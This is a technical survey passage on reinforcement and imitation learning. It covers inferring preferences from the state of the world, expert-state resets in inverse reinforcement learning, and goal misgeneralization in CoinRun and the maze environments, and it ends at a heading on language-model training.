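### Evidence in the state where a robot is switched on

People also leave evidence about their preferences without demonstrating anything. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have arranged. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In one of their simulated rooms, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she probably cares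 about it.

The algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, requires as input the room's dynamics, the number of steps T for which Alice has been acting, and a list of features that might matter, such as carpets and broken vases.

1. Guess a weight θ for each feature in Alice's reward.
2. Work out how an entropy-regularized Alice with these weights would act, and how likely each sequence of T steps would be.
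3. Add up the probabilities of all sequences that end in the state s₀ that the robot now sees. The total is p(s₀|θ), the probability of finding the room in this condition.
4. Change the weights in the direction that raises p(s₀|θ), and repeat. To find that direction, the algorithm treats each possible past as a demonstration and weights it by its probability given s₀.
5. Add the inferred reward to the reward for reaching the purple door, and plan a route.

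The robot walked around the vase. An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice is careful if an indifferent Alice would have been likely to break it. If an indifferent Alice would have broken it half the time and a careful Alice never would, finding it intact doubles the odds that she is careful. If an indifferent Alice would have broken it only 1% of the time, the odds rise by about 1%.

In another room, this dependence made the algorithm fail. Alice started in the bottom left corner, and every sensible route to her goal stayed far from the vase, just as sensible routes from start A stayed far from the hazard. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the door. Simpler methods that penalize changes to the room, regardless of what Alice wants, avoided the vase.

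Shah and colleagues then withheld Alice's starting position from the algorithm and treated every state as equally likely. The algorithm now allowed for pasts in which she began at the purple door and would have had to pass the vase, so it inferred that she cared about the vase, and the robot avoided it. But Alice had started in the corner, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared. In the original room, the same uncertainty made the inferred penalty smaller, because she would never have come near the vase from many of the possible starts.

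The robot also makes errors if it assumes the wrong value of T. If it assumes Alice has taken only one or two steps, it learns little about her reward. If it sees two apples in a basket and assumes she has had 100 steps to pick them, it concludes that she cares little about apples. Overestimating T does less harm to inferences about what to avoid, because a vase that is still intact after more steps is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it.

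Shah and colleagues tested this only in small grids with known dynamics and hand-picked features. They also point out that people can depend on conditions they did not create. The air contains oxygen despite human activity, so the algorithm would not infer that people want it there. The same limit applies to artificial starting states. If a simulator places vases at random, an intact vase at the start of an episode contains no information about what anyone wants.

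## What is gained and lost by resetting an imitator to expert states?

Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, but a trainer who only wants to imitate the expert doesn't have to choose among them. The trainer only needs a policy that does about as well as the expert under every candidate reward, since that includes the expert's true reward if it is one of the candidates.

### Imitation as a game

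This goal turns inverse reinforcement learning into a game between two parts of the training program. The reward player picks the candidate reward f under which the expert outscores the learner by the largest margin. The policy player then changes the policy π to close that margin. Together they look for

min over π of max over f of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ]

where π_E is the expert's policy and J is the total reward over an episode of T steps, without discounting.

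Suppose the robot in the five-square room still waits at the door. A reward for standing anywhere else on the route clearly separates it from the expert. Training on that reward may teach the robot to stop at the rug, so the next reward is higher at the lamp and the dock. Play continues until no candidate reward separates the robot from the expert by much. To keep the players from repeating the same cycle of moves, at least one of them adjusts to all earlier rounds together, not just the latest.

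This requires both demonstrations and the learner's own attempts. For an entropy-regularized version of the game, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a standard measure of the excess error falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Training can require far more attempts than demonstrations.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) use a tree of choices to show how much more interaction an imitator can need without resets to expert states. At each of T steps the learner picks one of |A| actions, and every sequence of actions ends at a different leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. The policy player has to try one sequence after another to find the rewarded leaf, so the number of interactions grows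 in proportion to |A|^T. With 3 actions and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion leaves. When the reward player moves the reward to another leaf, the search starts again.

Ordinary imitation games use the expert recordings to choose the reward but not to guide the search. This is odd, because the recordings already show a path through the tree.

### Learning the last step first

If the trainer can reset the learner to the expert's recorded states, the learner can skip most of the search. Swamy and colleagues build on *Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003), which presents a method for tasks with a known reward. The method trains a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last.

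1. For the last step, draw states from a reset distribution for that step, and pick the policy that earns the most there with a single action.
2. Go back one step and draw states from the reset distribution for that step. Pick the policy whose action earns the most when the policy from step 1 takes over afterwards.
3. Continue backwards to the start of the episode.

Suppose the prize in the tree is at the expert's leaf, and the learner resets to the expert's states. It starts one step from the prize and tries 3 actions. It then starts one step earlier, tries 3 actions again, and finishes the episode with the policy it has already found. Repeating this for a path of twenty steps takes 60 attempts instead of billions.

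Bagnell and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method. Scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the most by which the choice at any step falls short of the best available one. Then, for every reference policy that the learner can represent,

score of the result ≥ score of the reference policy − T·ε − T·distance

The distance measures how much the reset distribution differs from the distribution of states the reference policy visits. It sums the absolute differences in probability over all states and averages that sum over the time steps, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap.

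The last term means that the reset states determine which policies the learner is measured against. If the resets match the states the expert visits, and the learner can represent the expert's policy, the learned policy is nearly as good as the expert's. The guarantee doesn't extend to a better policy that visits different states.

Reset states can also come from a non-expert policy. In one test, Bagnell and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to swing along a bar, using reset states from a simpler policy that could already keep it moving. The new policy reduced the cost per step by 31%.

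### The same idea without a known reward

An imitator doesn't know the reward, so Swamy and colleagues put the backward search inside the game. Their first algorithm, *MMDP* (moment matching by dynamic programming), also starts at the last step and, for each step t, does the following:

1. Reset the learner to a state that the expert visited at step t.
2. Take one random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends.
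3. Repeat this many times to estimate what each action leads to.
4. Compare the expert's recorded actions with those of each possible policy for step t, letting the same later policies finish the episode in both cases. Pick the policy that leaves the reward player the smallest margin.

With a separate policy for each step, a task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, so the second algorithm, *NRMM* (no-regret moment matching), trains a single policy for all steps. It resets to an expert state from a random time step, takes a random action and lets the current policy finish the task. It then records how much reward followed the action, using the reward player's latest reward function. It trains the next policy on the records from all rounds so far.

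In both algorithms, the number of interactions per round grows at most in proportion to

T³ · |A|² / ε²

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithms of the number of policies and candidate rewards. MMDP needs T rounds, so for a fixed error ε, doubling the length of the task multiplies this limit by 16. In the tree, the same change squares the number of leaves, from 3.5 billion to about 10¹⁹.

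Many imitation algorithms find the best possible policy for each new reward, but a learner that practises only from expert states may not find that policy. If the reward player places the reward at the far right of the tree, no reset puts the learner near it. Swamy and colleagues concluded in an early draft that expert resets would not work in such algorithms, but later corrected this. The learner doesn't need to reach that reward, because the expert doesn't reach it either. If the learner does about as well as the expert under each reward in turn, and the reward player learns from all earlier rounds, then eventually no candidate reward separates the two by much.

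### An error that grows with the square of the length

The price of the easier search is a weaker guarantee. For both algorithms,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε̄ · T²

where ε̄ is the average training error. Rewards in this analysis lie between −1 and 1 per step, so no gap can exceed 2T, and the limit is informative only if ε̄ is below 2/T.

A walk along a cliff shows that the squared dependence on episode length can't be removed. The expert never falls. The learner copies the expert everywhere except in the first state, where it steps off the edge with probability 0.1 and then loses a point at every step. Over a 100-step episode, the learner loses 10 points on average.

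NRMM, however, starts each episode at a random point of the recording, so only one start in 100 is the first state. The training error, averaged over all starts and steps, is therefore 0.001, and the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If every episode began at the ordinary start, the same policy would have a training error of 0.1, and a limit proportional to T would also be 0.1 × 100 = 10. Expert resets make the training error a hundred times smaller without reducing the loss. Better coverage wouldn't help, because the resets already match the expert's visits exactly and the mismatch coefficient is 1.

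### Why trying things out still beats copying

Supervised copying of the expert's actions has a worst-case limit of the same form and needs no attempts. Swamy and colleagues use a corridor with three rows to show what the attempts add. At each step, the learner can move up a row, move down a row or stay where it is. It earns reward as long as it stays out of the bottom row, and the expert always stays in the middle row.

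Suppose the policy for the second step is flawed and moves down with probability 0.1, while all later policies stay in their row. A copier stays in the middle row on the first step, just like the expert. In one episode out of ten, it then moves to the bottom row and stays there. Over 100 steps, this lowers its score by 9.9 points on average.

MMDP tries each of the three first actions, then lets the flawed policy take over. Moving up is best because a slip from the top row leads only to the middle, and the learner loses nothing. But this result depends on the list of candidate rewards. If the list also included a reward for being in the middle row, the reward player could choose it and make moving up look like a mistake.

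Wu and Choudhury (2024) found a similar advantage in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*. Their learner had to descend a tree with seven levels, and 20% of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. It could undo a mistake by going back up, but the demonstrations never showed this because the expert never made a mistake. A policy trained by inverse reinforcement learning returned to the expert's path and earned more reward than a policy trained only to copy, which could not return.

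*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's errors can compound even when the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic. It also proves that sufficient coverage in the expert's data prevents this.

### Mixing expert and ordinary starts

Expert resets shorten the search, while training from ordinary starts captures the full effect of early mistakes. Swamy and colleagues combine them in *FILTER* (fast inverted loop training via expert resets), which begins each episode in an expert state with probability α and at the ordinary start otherwise. Kakade and Langford had recommended a similar mixture. The gap to the expert is then at most T² times the error measured from expert states or T times the error measured from ordinary starts, whichever is smaller. Swamy and colleagues could not prove more because they found no useful way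 to convert a neural network's error on the mixture into its error on either part.

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five simulated tasks, with ten runs of each method. Three were locomotion tasks (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah), for which every learner received 25 demonstrations. Copying alone matches the expert under those conditions, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, which was not done in the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze, and its actions were not randomly replaced.

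On four of the five tasks, FILTER found strong policies much faster than the same kind of imitation game without resets, and it also outperformed copying. The best mixture of expert and ordinary starts depended on the task. For locomotion, an even mixture (α = 0.5) worked better than expert starts alone. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the learner has to practise getting from its ordinary start to the recorded states, for instance by speeding up before it can match the expert's gait. Shifting gradually from expert to ordinary starts was no better than keeping the mixture even. In the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, expert starts alone worked best.

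The measured speed-up is based only on the interactions that train the policy. The reward player also needs four complete episodes in each round, which can add as many as 4,000 steps to a round of 5,000. Swamy and colleagues ran these extra episodes for both methods to keep the comparison fair, although a learner that always begins at the ordinary start could reuse episodes it already has. They did not test MMDP, because these tasks can last 1,000 steps.

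### How resets affect the inferred reward

The reward player needs complete episodes because it fits the reward to the difference between the expert's behaviour and the learner's. The trainer can measure this difference in two ways.

There are two ways to compare a learner with the expert it imitates. The first is to run the learner from the ordinary start and compare its states and actions with the expert's at every step. The second uses only what follows a reset. The trainer resets the learner to an expert state, takes the expert's action and lets the learner finish the episode, then resets again and lets the learner choose that action too. The difference in total reward measures how much reward the learner's choice loses. By the performance difference lemma, the sum of these differences over all time steps equals, on average, the difference in total reward between whole expert and learner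 episodes.

Comparing whole episodes is much less noisy than comparing only the parts after a reset. If the reward at each step varies independently with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is 2Tσ² for whole episodes of T steps and T(T − 1)σ² for the parts after a reset. With 100 steps, these are 200σ² and 9,900σ². Swamy and colleagues also found that whole episodes worked better in practice, and FILTER uses them.

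In FILTER, resets affect the reward only indirectly, by changing the policy that the reward player has to tell apart from the expert. A cruder method that compared the learner's behaviour after a reset with the rest of the expert's recording could distort the reward directly, because early mistakes would get too little weight. On the cliff, 99 out of 100 such comparisons would show no difference.

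### Staying near the expert without resets

A laboratory can't place a real robot in mid-air, halfway through a backflip. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give this example in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and propose keeping the learner near the expert's states without resets. Their method assigns low values to actions missing from the data. In the tree, the recordings never show a move to the right, so the method gives that move a low value and the learner goes left without searching the other branches.

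A simpler method adds the expert's recorded steps to the memory from which the learner trains. Wu and Choudhury did this and also used the expert's next action to improve the learner's value estimates. On four locomotion tasks, their learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 to 18 times as fast as a standard method. However, adding the recordings alone does not stop a learner from trying every branch of the tree.

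### When the learner can't do what the expert does

Most of these guarantees compare the learner with the expert and assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study the case where it doesn't, which they consider common in practice. For example, a self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at an intersection. A humanoid robot's limbs don't match a person's, and even two robots of the same model differ because of wear and manufacturing flaws.

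Expert resets can waste practice when the learner lacks some of the expert's abilities. The learner may be unable to reach a state it is reset to, like a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't jump high enough to get there. Or it may be able to reach the state but not continue as the expert did. For example, a robot arm may bring a peg to a hole as a person would, then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

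The 2003 guarantee compares the learner only with policies in its own class whose state visits are close to the reset distribution. If no policy in the class can follow the expert's path, their state visits are all far from that distribution, and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

A trainer could instead look for the policy in the class whose visits are closest to the expert's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm that nearly achieves this with a reasonable number of demonstrations, but it requires knowing the dynamics and comparing every pair of policies, or about 500 billion comparisons for a class of a million. They also cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues showing that no method is efficient in all cases. Without further assumptions, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of policies, which may be as high as 2^T, even if the learner can query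 how valuable any action would be to the expert.

A practical guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the policy class. *Policy completeness*, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues define it, requires that for any policy in the class and any time step, the class contain a policy that picks the best action in every state at that step, given that the original policy takes over afterwards. This is much stronger than requiring the class to contain the best policy for the task. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when a class meets only the weaker condition, policy search by dynamic programming can need a number of samples exponential in T, even with good resets.

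In imitation the reward changes from round to round, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure how far the class falls short in the worst case. Their *reward-agnostic policy completeness error* is

e = max over π and r of [ E maxₐ A(s, a) − max over π′ of E A(s, π′) ]

Here E is an average over the expert's states, A is the advantage under policy π and reward r, and A(s, π′) is that advantage averaged over the actions π′ would take in state s. The maxima over π and π′ cover only policies in the learner's class. The first part is the improvement from choosing the best action in every state, and the second is the largest improvement the class allows. A robot that can't copy the expert's exact movements may still have a small error if its own movements achieve nearly as much.

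### Three sources of error

Their algorithm is called *GUITAR* (guiding imitators with arbitrary resets). In each round, the reward player makes a cautious adjustment to the reward, and policy search by dynamic programming then trains a policy on it. With expert resets and unlimited demonstrations, the average gap to the expert is at most

T·e + T²·ε + T·√(ln R / n)

where ε is the error left by the policy search, R is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. The last column of the table assumes T = 100, e = 0.05, ε = 0.0002, R = 1,000 and n = 10,000.

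| Term | Cause | Remedy | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T·e | The policy class is too limited for the reset states | Another policy class or other resets | 5 |
| T²·ε | The policy search stops early | More interactions | 2 |
| T·√(ln R / n) | The reward player is still adjusting | More rounds | 2.6 |

With a limited number of demonstrations, there is a further term for sampling error.

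Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasize that the first term grows only in proportion to T, so the limits of the policy class don't cause quadratic errors. But rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed T, and the bound is informative only if e is below 1. In principle, e can be as large as T.

They also acknowledge that their analysis ignores whether a learner can recover from a mistake. No policy can recover on the cliff, but e does not reflect this.

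### Starting where the learner can follow

If the learner can't reach the expert's states, a better target is π⋆, the best policy the learner can carry out. It is the policy in the class that leaves the reward player the smallest margin. Resets that cover the states π⋆ visits make the learner compete with a policy it can match. Nobody knows π⋆ before training, but earlier recordings of the same robot may contain many of those states, even if the robot performed badly. GUITAR can add such *offline data* to its starting states while the reward player still compares the learner with the expert.

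How much this helps depends on C, the mismatch coefficient between π⋆'s visits and those of the policy that produced the offline data. With N expert samples and M offline samples, the analysis limits the first source of error by e·T times the smaller of

1 + √(c/N) and C · (1 + √(c/(N + M)))

where c grows with the logarithms of the number of policies and candidate rewards. The offline data helps if the second expression is smaller. Suppose c is 20 and the trainer has 50 expert samples. Then 10,000 offline samples help if C is below about 1.56. If the trainer already has 10,000 expert samples, C must be below about 1.01. Since C is never less than 1, the formula favours offline data mainly when demonstrations are scarce or the data matches π⋆ almost perfectly.

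The comparison holds e fixed, but e is an average over the reset states. Moving the starts to states the learner can handle may also reduce e, a benefit the formula does not include.

### A blocked maze

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested the choice of starting states in a small maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The expert reached the goal through the top corridor and earned a reward of 1.0. A block closed that corridor in the learner's maze, so the learner had to take the bottom one, which earned at most 0.9. The expert data and the offline data each contained 100,000 state-action pairs, and the offline data came from a policy already trained in the learner's maze. Because the two routes differ, the reward player's only input was how far across the maze the robot had moved.

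One experiment compared three sets of starting states in the same imitation game: the ordinary start, the expert's states and the offline states. Over ten runs, only the learner with offline starts could solve the maze. The learner that started from the expert's states practiced in a corridor that it could not enter from the ordinary start.

In a milder test, the learner could use the same route as the expert but had only 50 steps, too few to reach the second half of the maze. Over five runs, it learned faster when it started only from states in the first half than when it started from states across the whole recording, but the advantage was smaller than in the blocked maze.

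These experiments used nearly ideal offline data. In the blocked maze, the data came from a policy already trained to solve the learner's task, so the result is good evidence about where practice should begin but doesn't show that a trainer could find such states beforehand. The same applies to a test in which the researchers changed the limb sizes and joint ranges of two simulated robots. Resetting the learner to the expert's states would have deformed its body, so they used states from a policy trained with the new body. The learner improved faster from these states than from ordinary starts.

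A harder set of tests used less than one full episode of expert data, plus offline data from an expert policy that sometimes acted at random. The learner could not reset to arbitrary states, so a policy trained to copy the data played the first part of some episodes before the learner took over. These different starts improved imitation on tasks where the copying policy performed well, but had no visible benefit on the humanoid, where it performed poorly.

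Covering every state that π⋆ visits may not be necessary. In two large mazes, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the demonstrations by length. A learner that started from states in demonstrations shorter than 500 steps did about as well as one that started from states in all of them, but a learner that used only the longer demonstrations failed to solve the task. The shorter demonstrations were concentrated closer to the goals. The theory does not explain why some parts of a good policy's path make better starting points than others.

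## Can rare training levels decide which goal is learned?

In most of the experiments so far, poorly chosen starts left the learner without some skill, such as placing the last blocks of a tower. Starts can also determine which goal a skilled learner pursues. Suppose the robot's charging dock is at the far end of the room in every training episode. A policy that heads for the dock and a policy that heads for the far end earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. If someone later moves the dock to the middle of the room, a robot following the second policy will still steer around the furniture, but it will drive past the dock.

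This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This can happen even when the trainer specifies the reward correctly, so it is a separate problem from the ambiguity of rewards inferred from demonstrations.

Many simulators generate a new *level* for each episode, with its own walls, obstacles and objects. The layout is part of the state, so sampling a level at reset means sampling a starting state. The reset distribution μ therefore determines how often the learner encounters a level where the two goals require different behaviour.

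### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game described in OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. A program generates the levels. Each has obstacles along the way and a single coin at the end, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on 100,000 such levels. The policy always started on the left, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the policy on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, it still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

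To see how much variety would prevent this, they trained more policies with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 20% of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

A policy that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so success rates in this game need careful reading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard policy collected the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline policy in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard policy may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether a policy seeks the coin, by making the coin invisible. A policy trained with the coin always at the end earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible, so it was probably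 not looking for the coin.

Shah and colleagues also tried placing the coin at random within the last 20% of every level, rather than anywhere in a few levels. Policies trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where no training coin had been. Such limited variety was not enough in a maze game, however. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a region around the upper right corner, and it kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

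### What makes a wrong goal likely

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new levels, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not later. Neither condition determines which goal the policy will follow, but Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour goals that depend on simpler features or bring more frequent success.

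Even "the end of the level" was an ambiguous goal. When Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the policy could pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right. The network that estimated values during training had learned to value the wall, although the two networks had trained together on the same levels with the same reward. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference.

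Pursuing a wrong goal also differs from incompetence. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the policy has the abilities that the intended task requires in the new situation, for instance because it would succeed after a little extra training. Its behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal. This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require the network to represent a goal.

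Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed set of reactions. They tried it on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal was moved and the path still led to its old position, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour. When the start was moved and the path was random until it met a memorized route, the test gave a probability of 7%.

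Short training episodes can hide the difference between two goals, much as a fixed layout can. In a grid game designed by Shah and colleagues, apples earn a reward, monsters cause a loss, and shields protect against monsters. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so a policy that always prefers shields does well. In 200-step tests, policies trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after they had destroyed all the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. In principle, starting some of the short episodes without monsters would also provide the missing experience of monster-free situations.

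### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns these observations into a theory. It compares the intended goal with one wrong goal and sorts levels into two kinds. In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one, so training there can never discourage the wrong goal. In a *distinguishing level*, some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C.

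Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share where the policy will be used. The dangerous case is a small α with a large β. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ

where both returns count the intended reward. (The regret-guided board-game programs used the word for something else, the error in their own evaluations.)

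Standard training maximizes the average return over levels drawn from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls short by more than βC in deployment.

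The proof is short. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In the room example, suppose reaching the dock is worth 1 and the dock is somewhere other than the far end in 1% of training episodes. The policy that drives to the far end then averages 0.99 in training. If the dock is elsewhere in 90% of the rooms where the robot will work, the same policy averages 0.1 there.

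The mismatch coefficient shows the same risk. Distinguishing levels make up 90% of the task but only 1% of the training starts, so the coefficient is at least 90, and an agent with a loss of 0.01 in training could have a loss of 0.9 in use.

This theorem only shows that the wrong goal is possible. Many other policies also come within ε of the best average, including the one that drives to the dock, and the theorem doesn't predict which of them training will find.

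### Training against the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is *minimax regret*. A second part of the training program, the *adversary*, picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those levels to reduce it. The policy that drives to the far end has a regret of 1 in any room where the dock is elsewhere, however rare those rooms are. The adversary therefore picks those rooms, and the average regret on the training levels becomes 1 instead of 0.01.

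They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return in use, whatever α and β are.

1. The policy can see the whole level, so it can choose the best behaviour for each level separately. Some policy therefore has no regret anywhere, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels.
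3. The levels the policy meets in use are one such mixture.

If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

The first step fails when the policy can't observe everything that matters. In the earlier example of the cup that may be cracked, acting earns 1 if the cup is intact and −10 if it is cracked, while waiting earns 0. A policy that acts with probability p has a regret of 1 − p with an intact cup and 10p with a cracked one. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p = 1/11, where both regrets are about 0.91. If 5% of cups are cracked, this cautious policy earns about 0.04 per attempt on average, while always acting would earn 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem for limited observations has an extra term for this loss, which is about 0.41 here.

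Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that regret no policy can remove also causes trouble during training, because the adversary may end up choosing only levels where no further improvement is possible. If the robot also had a regret of 0.5 on another task that it could easily learn, the adversary would still keep presenting cups, because their regret of 0.91 is larger. The paper proposes a refinement of minimax regret to address this.

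Choosing the levels where the policy earns the lowest return doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but the lowest returns come from levels that nobody can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in one of their mazes, in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels. The policies then performed badly even in levels where the two goals agreed. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an unsolvable level.

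### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse in 13-by-13 mazes. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They then evaluated the policies on levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly how large α had to be before training on randomly drawn levels produced the intended behaviour.

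| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels | α needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

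Below these shares, the policies still did well in non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the wrong goal in distinguishing levels, so they had not simply failed to learn.

The thresholds should not be taken as general rules. In Cheese on a Dish, the policy's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, random levels worked fairly well even when α was small.

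The researchers compared training on random levels with two methods of *unsupervised environment design*, which adapts the training levels to the learner. *Robust prioritized level replay* draws new levels from the same generator, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer of 4,096. The policy trains only on levels from the buffer. *ACCEL* also makes altered copies of the levels in its buffer, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse. In the main experiments, these edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one or the reverse, so editing could produce more distinguishing levels only from those already in the buffer.

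Both methods require the best possible return in each level. The researchers used either the exact value, which they could calculate for these small mazes, or the highest return the learner had achieved in that level.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal at an α of 1%, where training on random levels had failed, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Based on Abdel Sadek and colleagues' settings, their generator supplied about 1.6 million new levels during a run in either cheese maze. At the lowest share, only about 16 of those were distinguishing levels. ACCEL could recognize such levels by their high regret and fill its buffer with variations on them, whereas a policy trained on random levels was trained on each of them only once.

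Regret-based training took about twice as long, because the program also tries out levels that the policy doesn't train on. In Cheese on a Dish with an α of 0.1%, a policy trained on random levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, however, even 1,500 million steps on random levels gave worse results than most regret-based methods achieved with 200 million.

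### When the regret estimate is wrong

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with *estimated* regret did worse than training on random levels and its adversary did not favour distinguishing levels.

The estimate depends on what the learner has already achieved. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and a good policy could open all three chests for a return of nearly 3. The current policy wastes time on keys and opens only one chest, so its true regret is about 2. If no attempt has opened more than one chest, the estimated regret is zero and the level looks mastered. A single lucky attempt can reveal the best return in the cheese mazes, but opening all three chests by chance is much less likely.

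Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse by multiplying levels that only seemed to have high regret. The same method succeeded in this maze when it used the exact best return, so the estimate was at fault. But exact values are rarely available in practice. To get them for Keys and Chests, the researchers had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in every level.

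Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose an estimate based on negative advantages, which measure how much worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. It outperformed existing estimates in their experiments and, when combined with a new way of generating levels, consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aim to improve performance in new levels generally, so these results don't by themselves show that the estimate would correct a wrong goal.

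### Levels the generator cannot produce

The minimax-regret guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. The original CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, so an adversary limited to that generator could rearrange platforms and monsters but not move the coin. The policy that runs to the right would therefore have no regret. Langosco and colleagues had to modify the game to create levels that distinguish seeking the coin from running right.

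The maze experiments confirm this limit. As α fell, the adversaries found fewer distinguishing levels, and each regret-based method that relied on the generator to supply them eventually failed. When α was zero, the main version of ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to multiply. Another version could also edit levels by moving the cheese to a random place, or by switching between many keys and many chests. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal even when α was zero, but only because the researchers had included edits that could create distinguishing levels.

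The designer doesn't have to know the wrong goal in advance, as long as the generator can vary the right feature, even very rarely, and the adversary identifies the resulting levels. This favours generators that vary as many features as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task. The variation may not have to be complete. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the cheese move only within a small region around the corner, then evaluated the policy with cheese anywhere in the maze. Training on random levels failed for every region size, while regret-based training succeeded in some cases.

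A policy that succeeds on average can still fail in particular cases. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers took one trained policy from each setting and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 positions. More advanced methods and larger values of α produced policies that got the cheese in more positions, but some policies still failed in some of them.

The method also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. If a programmer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner because the cheese was always there, a policy that went to the corner would have no regret when the cheese was moved. The adversary would then have no reason to choose levels with the cheese elsewhere, and training on them would reinforce the wrong goal.

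## What do language models learn when training starts partway through an answer?

In the cheese mazes, the learner rarely practised on the levels it needed because the generator rarely produced them. A language model that trains on hard mathematics questions also has too little to learn from. It sees the questions in every round of training, but it almost never answers one correctly, and only correct answers earn a reward.

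### Eight wrong answers

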